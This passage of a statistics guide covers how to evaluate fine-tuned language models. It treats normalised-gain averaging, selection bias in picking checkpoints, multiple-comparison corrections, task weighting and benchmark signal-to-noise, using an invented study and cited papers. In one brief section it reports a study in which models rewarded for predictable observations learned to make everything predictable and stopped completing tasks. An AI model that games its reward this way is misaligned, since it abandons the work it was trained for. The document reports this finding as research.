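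### The ratio of averages and the average of ratios

The two ways of averaging shares over several learners can differ even when every score is exact. Hake (2006), in *Two Ways to Calculate the Normalized Gain for a Course*, discusses a class of two students:

| Student | Before | After | Gain | Headroom | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 95 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
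| Total | | | 70 | 125 | 0.56 |

The average of the two shares is 0.65. The ratio of averages, which Hake uses, is 70/125 = 0.56. It is lower because student B, with four times the headroom, counts four times as much as student A.

Bao showed that the average of ratios is larger than the ratio of averages if the students who start high improve by at least as many points as the others, and usually smaller if low starters improve much more. The difference therefore shows which students the teaching helped most. In simulated classes of 100 students, the average of ratios was between 22% below and 19% above the ratio of averages. Hake puts the difference at under 5% for most classes of more than about 20 students. McKagan and colleagues found that some researchers print the formula for the ratio of averages but compute the average of ratios.

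Noise is a stronger reason to prefer the ratio of averages. Averaging the scores first gives a more precise headroom to divide by. An average of ratios divides by each noisy headroom separately, and Nissen and colleagues point out that a single student's share can be as low as about −32.

Averaging more ratios does not remove this bias. Navarrete and colleagues find that measurement error makes the average of ratios too low, while the bias in the ratio of averages disappears as the sample grows. If a team drew many pools like the nearly saturated one, each with new questions, and computed a share for each, the shares would average about 0.15, although the true share is 0.20. Dividing the average gain by the average headroom would give a figure close to 0.20. In Franz's simulations, confidence intervals based on the average of ratios became less reliable when the sample grew from 20 to 500,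 because they narrowed around a biased value.

In extreme cases, an average of ratios carries no more information than a single ratio. If the numerator and denominator are independent and normally distributed around zero, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Burkholder and colleagues argued that the normalised gains of whole classes are approximately Cauchy, and that averaging them is therefore meaningless. Coletta (2023) disputes this in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*. The objection to averaging seems unlikely to hold for typical physics classes, which start far from full marks, but it should worry anyone who averages normalised gains from nearly saturated benchmarks.

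For repeated training runs from one base model, the two methods agree if all runs use the same base score, because then every run has the same headroom. The three runs of the invented study have shares of 0.15, 0.075 and 0.19, which average 0.14, and their mean gain of 5.5 points divided by 40 is also 0.14. If each run has its own base evaluation, the team should pool the base scores before dividing. (Averaging over different tasks raises further problems.)

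### More base answers, a separate baseline and the raw numbers

The easiest improvement is to sample the base model more often. In the invented study, sampling eight base answers per question instead of one reduces the standard error of the share from 0.080 to 0.068. Sampling eight answers from the fine-tuned model as well reduces it to 0.046. For a claim about new questions, the standard error cannot fall below 0.039, however many answers are sampled for the same 200 questions. Extra base answers are especially useful when a study compares several arms, because every arm uses the same base score. Near the ceiling, harder questions help more than extra answers because they increase the headroom.

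A separate baseline removes the false patterns. To test whether shares depend on the starting score, one set of base answers should supply the starting score and a second set the share. An unlucky answer then no longer affects both the starting score and the share. Duan used two sets in a similar way for gains on single problems.

The same precaution matters when a team picks hard questions. Suppose the team in the invented study reports the gain on the 80 questions that the base model got wrong. The base score there is 0 by construction, and the fine-tuned model gets 30 right, for an apparent share of 30/80 = 0.375. But if the base model answered those questions again, it would get about 18 right by luck. With the new answers as the baseline, the gain is 12 questions out of a headroom of 62, a share of 0.19. About half of the apparent share came from using the same answers to choose the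 questions and measure the baseline.

When you calculate a single share on a pool chosen in advance, you can use the same base answers in the gain and the headroom. Using different answers would lose the partial offset between the two errors and make the estimate noisier. Both scores must, however, come from the same evaluation protocol. Nadaf refuses to combine rates from different question sets or judging runs in one ratio, and the same caution applies to a base score copied from another paper.

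Finally, the report should print the raw gain and the headroom beside every share. For the three pools, with Bonett–Price intervals for the gain, Wilson intervals for the headroom and Fieller intervals for the share, this gives:

| Pool | Scores | Gain in points | Headroom in points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented study | 0.60 to 0.66 | 6.0 (−0.9 to 12.8) | 40 (33.5 to 46.9) | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.30) |
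| Nearly saturated | 0.95 to 0.96 | 1.0 (−2.4 to 4.3) | 5 (2.7 to 9.0) | 0.20 (−0.78 to 0.69) |
| Three base errors | 0.985 to 0.99 | 0.5 (−1.7 to 2.7) | 1.5 (0.5 to 4.3) | not reported |

The second model gained a larger share of its headroom than the first, but the other columns show that its whole advantage comes from a net difference of two questions out of 200.

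## Compare several checkpoints, methods or tasks without favouring lucky ones

A training run usually leaves several checkpoints, and many teams score them all and report the best. Suppose the invented run saved ten equally good checkpoints, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3 points, too high, so a true gain of 3 points would appear as about 6.

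Statisticians call this selection bias. With the same noise, it is about 1 point for two candidates, 4 for thirty and 5 for a hundred. It also arises when a team picks the best of several recipes, prompts or random seeds.

Scoring all checkpoints on the same questions reduces the bias, because an easy set raises every score without changing the ranking. If each checkpoint answered its own 200 questions, the noise would be about 3.4 points instead of 2, and the bias about 5 points instead of 3. The remaining bias comes from lucky answers and from questions that happen to suit one checkpoint, which the checkpoints don't share.

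Real checkpoints do differ in quality, so choosing between them can help. If their true scores have a standard deviation τ and the noise has a standard deviation σ, then on average, for ten checkpoints,

apparent advantage of the winner = 1.54 × √(τ² + σ²)

true advantage of the winner = 1.54 × τ²/√(τ² + σ²)

both measured from the average checkpoint. With τ = 1 and σ = 2, the winner looks 3.4 points better than average and is really 0.7 points better. The harm comes from reporting the score that decided the choice:

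| Procedure | True advantage | Reported advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Pick on the evaluation pool and report that score | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Pick on a separate pool of 200 questions | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pick on the evaluation pool, then re-score the winner on 200 new questions | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pick on half of the 200 questions and report the other half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always take the final checkpoint, if it is an average one | 0 | 0 |

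### How large the bias is in practice

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured the bias directly in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using 75 completed training runs, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. For every run, they split the evaluation questions in half at random, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. Over 200 splits per run, the chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34). Nearly all of the apparent improvement was luck, which came from the questions and not from randomness in the models' answers, since the models ran at temperature zero.

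Other studies looked for the bias and found little. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. Choosing a checkpoint on the test set instead of a validation set raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.008 on five tasks and by 0.019 on a sixth. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeated its choice on 200 random halves of its 100 prompts, and the results on the other halves matched the reported ones. The bias is small when one checkpoint is clearly best or when several are nearly tied with little noise. The check is worth running because nobody knows beforehand whether either condition holds.

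### Four ways to avoid the bias

Choosing checkpoints on a separate pool removes the bias from the reported score, but a small pool can't be relied on to identify the best checkpoint. *TrialJev* (2026), a system for matching patients to clinical trials, used only 15 patients to choose checkpoints. In one run the loss on these patients fluctuated between 0.54 and 1.04, and the selected checkpoints had losses close to those from guessing.

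Chang and colleagues also tested how large the pool needs to be. In 60 mathematical runs, choosing by accuracy on 305 to 313 validation examples gave a checkpoint 0.32 points better than choosing on 32, but only 0.01 points better than the final checkpoint (interval −0.33 to 0.35). Compared with the final checkpoint, choosing on 32 examples was about 0.3 points worse, and choosing the lowest validation loss, a common default, was 0.70 points worse. Twelve new runs on commonsense questions showed the same pattern with 1,024 validation questions.

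Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained three small models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and saved ten checkpoints per run (*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*). In the runs trained on school mathematics, the checkpoint with the best validation reward scored higher than the last one in six of twelve comparisons and lower in the other six. Their method ranks checkpoints by training reward on the questions where the model was least certain. The checkpoints it chose scored 0.7 points higher on average than the last checkpoint, but two-thirds of that lead came from a test with only 50 problems.

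The selection pool also needs a sound grader. *PragReST* (2026) generated fresh questions for choosing checkpoints but graded them with the judge that had supplied the training reward. Reusing the judge may favour a checkpoint that exploits it, though doing so would not raise the checkpoint's scores on separate test benchmarks. *AIPO* (2026) used the same validation questions, schedule and selection rule for every method, including its own, so none had more chances to get a lucky score.

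Reporting a fixed step avoids checkpoint selection, provided the team names the step before training. This can be sensible even with plenty of data. *FREA* (2026), a benchmark on whether chemical reactions are feasible, compared checkpoints from seven models on 10,000 validation examples. For each model, between 39% and 75% of the later checkpoints were within the best one's 95% interval, so the paper reports all seven at step 20,000. The same model came out best whether the paper used the final checkpoints or ones picked using the benchmark's own answers.

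Comparing recipes at a fixed training step is risky if their performance can collapse late in training. Reporting both the selected and the final checkpoint shows whether the choice of checkpoint changes the conclusion. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reported both for 18 reinforcement-learning runs with limits on answer length, and its conclusion held for both checkpoints in every run.

Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints reduces the effect of one lucky score. If the noise is independent, averaging three scores cuts a standard deviation of 2 points to about 1.2. However, the average describes several models, while a user gets only one. Averaging also doesn't remove any error from the choice of questions that the checkpoints share.

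*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses a related safeguard to compare ways of weighting answers in reinforcement learning. It evaluates each method at its peak, but only where results stayed similar for at least 1,000 steps. This guards against picking a brief spike, but the chosen steps for the smaller model range from 17,500 to 50,000, and longer training gives a method more chances to peak. The paper's new method, FADE, solved 40.7% of problems on one version of a programming benchmark and 56.1% on another, compared with 40.3% and 56.3% for the best fixed weighting. Differences this small could easily come from the choice of step. The choice of step is a less likely explanation for FADE's lead of more than 3 points over a standard variant of GRPO.

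Re-scoring the winner works best with new questions, because new answers to the old questions would preserve any advantage the winner got from questions that happened to suit it. The base model should answer the new questions too, so that the gain remains a paired difference.

### Correct for the number of tests

Testing several recipes for significance can favour lucky ones, just as choosing the largest estimate can. If none of five recipes has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

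Testing many pairs of models raises the chance of a false positive, even though tests that share models are not independent. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. On real results from six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards.

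The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, m. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the p-value at rank i with 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest p-value that passes, and rejects the hypotheses for that p-value and all smaller ones.

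Suppose the invented team compares five recipes with the base model:

| Recipe | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Four recipes pass without correction. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps A, B and C, Holm keeps A and B, and Bonferroni keeps only A.

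Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, however the tests depend on each other. It suits a paper that will recommend each successful recipe. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a suitable way. A team can use it for screening when it will retest the accepted recipes and can tolerate a few mistakes.

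A correction for multiple comparisons must count every comparison the team made, including those left out of the paper. Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with about 14,000 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant, though all three would have been without it, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 by the ordinary unpaired formula. Some of them might be significant in a paired analysis, but the individual answers it requires were not public.

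None of these procedures shrinks the estimates, so the measured gain of the best recipe is still likely to be too large.

### Twenty-nine arms with 140 games each

Wang (July 2026), not the Wang who measured evaluation noise, faced this problem on a larger scale in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained models to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and tested whether rewarding them for predicting what they would see next helped. When all attempts in a group failed, differences in these predictions could dominate the reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified them. The models learned to make everything predictable and stopped completing tasks.

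During training, Wang averaged the last six validation scores of each run, which cut the noise from 8.4 points to 3.4. The final checkpoints of 29 arms then each played the same 140 games, and five of the new scores differed from the earlier averages by more than 10 points. In another environment, re-scoring moved one result by 13.9 points and twice changed a conclusion. Some of these differences may be real, because the averages cover six checkpoints and the new scores cover only the last.

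The study reports a Wilson interval for every arm. The main baseline won 42.9% of its games (interval 35.0% to 51.2%). Because 29 arms give 406 possible pairs, Wang draws firm conclusions only from gaps of at least 25 points with non-overlapping intervals.

That threshold is reasonable for the number of comparisons. Near a 50% success rate, the difference between two arms has an unpaired standard error of 6 points, and a Bonferroni correction over 406 pairs requires a gap of about 23 points. One arm, trained to predict random words as a side task, won 87.1% of games, while the arm trained on correct predictions won 68.6%. Their intervals don't overlap, but the 18.5-point gap is too small for Wang's rule and narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold, which is lower at these win rates. A paired analysis might detect smaller gaps, because all arms played the same games.

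Wang acknowledges that the rule does not cover run noise. Two runs of one recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model won 0% and 85% of their games, so runs of the same recipe can differ by far more than 25 points. With the smaller model, training on correct predictions beat the baseline by 25.7, 17.2 and 3.5 points for three seeds. Only the first gap passes the rule, and Wang calls that gap categorical. The average gap is about 15 points, with an interval from about −2 to 33 based on the three runs per arm. The collapse is much better established because it recurred across model sizes and settings.

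### Combine gains from several tasks

Averaging over tasks avoids picking the one with the best result, but the team still has to choose the weights. Suppose one recipe is tested on two tasks, the two pools of 200 questions from the earlier example. The first has a headroom of 0.40 and a share of 0.15, and the second has a headroom of 0.05 and a share of 0.20.

| Summary | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
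|---|---|---|---|
| Mean raw gain | 3.5 points | 1.9 points | −0.2 to 7.2 |
| Equal-weight mean of the two shares | 0.175 | 0.15 | −0.11 to 0.46 |
| Total gain over total headroom | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.31 |

In the equal-weight mean, closing a tenth of the gap on one task counts as much as closing a tenth on the other. Asawa and colleagues use it in Continual Learning Bench because their tasks have different reward scales, and because a task with little headroom would otherwise hardly affect the result. But that task then contributes its noise as well, and in the example the nearly saturated pool accounts for 93% of the variance of the mean. Asawa and colleagues reduce this danger by including only tasks on which systems start well below the maximum.

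Dividing total gain by total headroom gives the share of all errors that training removed. Here the base model made 80 + 10 = 90 errors and the fine-tuned model made 14 fewer. The first task gets 89% of the weight because it has 89% of the headroom. This summary is suitable when the reader cares about total failures and the tasks use the same reward scale. Adding big blinds from poker to the share of repaired software bugs would be meaningless.

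A reader who cares equally about mathematics and medicine should prefer equal weights, as long as each task has enough headroom to give a usable share. If the goal is to estimate the expected change in reward over a known mix of uses, weighting the raw gains by that mix is simpler than using either share.

The interval for the total ratio in the table just excludes zero, while the interval for the equal-weight mean includes it by a wide margin. Choosing between the two measures after seeing these intervals would again favour a lucky result. The weights therefore belong in the plan written before the study, and the individual task results belong beside the average. All three intervals are calculated with the two tasks held fixed. A claim about new tasks would have to account for variation between tasks, which two tasks are far too few to estimate.

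### Prefer benchmarks with more signal than noise

Some benchmarks are better than others at separating good training choices from bad ones. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied this for pretraining, the initial training on general text. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

over the final checkpoints of models trained with similar amounts of computation, and

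noise = standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores / their mean

within one training run. The signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second.

Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets, then train a large model on the best one. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that the small and large models rank in the same order, so guessing gives 50%. In a test with 25 datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy across benchmarks, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

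The table shows some of their results for the usual score and for bits per byte, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and the decisions are predictions of the ranking at that size, based on models with 150 million.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
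|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

Luck alone can produce a low ratio, because the gap between the best and worst scores includes noise and tends to grow with the number of models. For 25 equally good models with independent noise, the gap would be about 3.9 standard deviations, so a ratio below 4 is no evidence of real differences. The two mathematics tests have ratios below 4, and decisions based on them were no better than a coin toss, probably because such small models can hardly solve the problems.

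Three changes improved the benchmarks. Switching to bits per byte raised decision accuracy on 90% of them. Averaging the last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy for the 30-task average by 2.4 percentage points. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised it by 2.6 points over the full test. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with many labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be there by chance.

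The results carry over to fine-tuning only in part. Heineman and colleagues limit their conclusions to small-to-large predictions in pretraining and to noise that arises during training. Teams can still usefully compare the score differences between recipes with those between neighbouring checkpoints. If the recipes differ by little more than the checkpoints do, the benchmark cannot rank them. Averaging over a window of checkpoints fixed in advance should help wherever checkpoint noise is large. Filtering subtasks is riskier, because it is another kind of selection and changes what the benchmark measures. A team that tries it should test the chosen subtasks on models it did not use to choose them.

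Variation between late checkpoints may be a poor measure of noise in fine-tuning. In pretraining, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different initial values and ten with different data orders, and found that benchmarks with more variation between runs also had more variation between late checkpoints. Checkpoint variation could therefore stand in for variation between runs. But in Wang's study, one 8-billion-parameter run stayed at exactly zero for 27 evaluations in a row while another run of the same recipe did very well. A noise estimate from the failed run's checkpoints would be zero, despite the large difference between the two runs.

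Using bits per byte was the most effective change in pretraining, but it is also the hardest to transfer to fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues found that choosing checkpoints by their loss on validation answers, a very similar measure, gave lower accuracy than keeping the final checkpoint. This doesn't contradict the pretraining result, because choosing a checkpoint is a different decision from choosing a dataset. But before relying on bits per byte, a fine-tuning team should check that it ranks their own models in the same order as the reward they care about.
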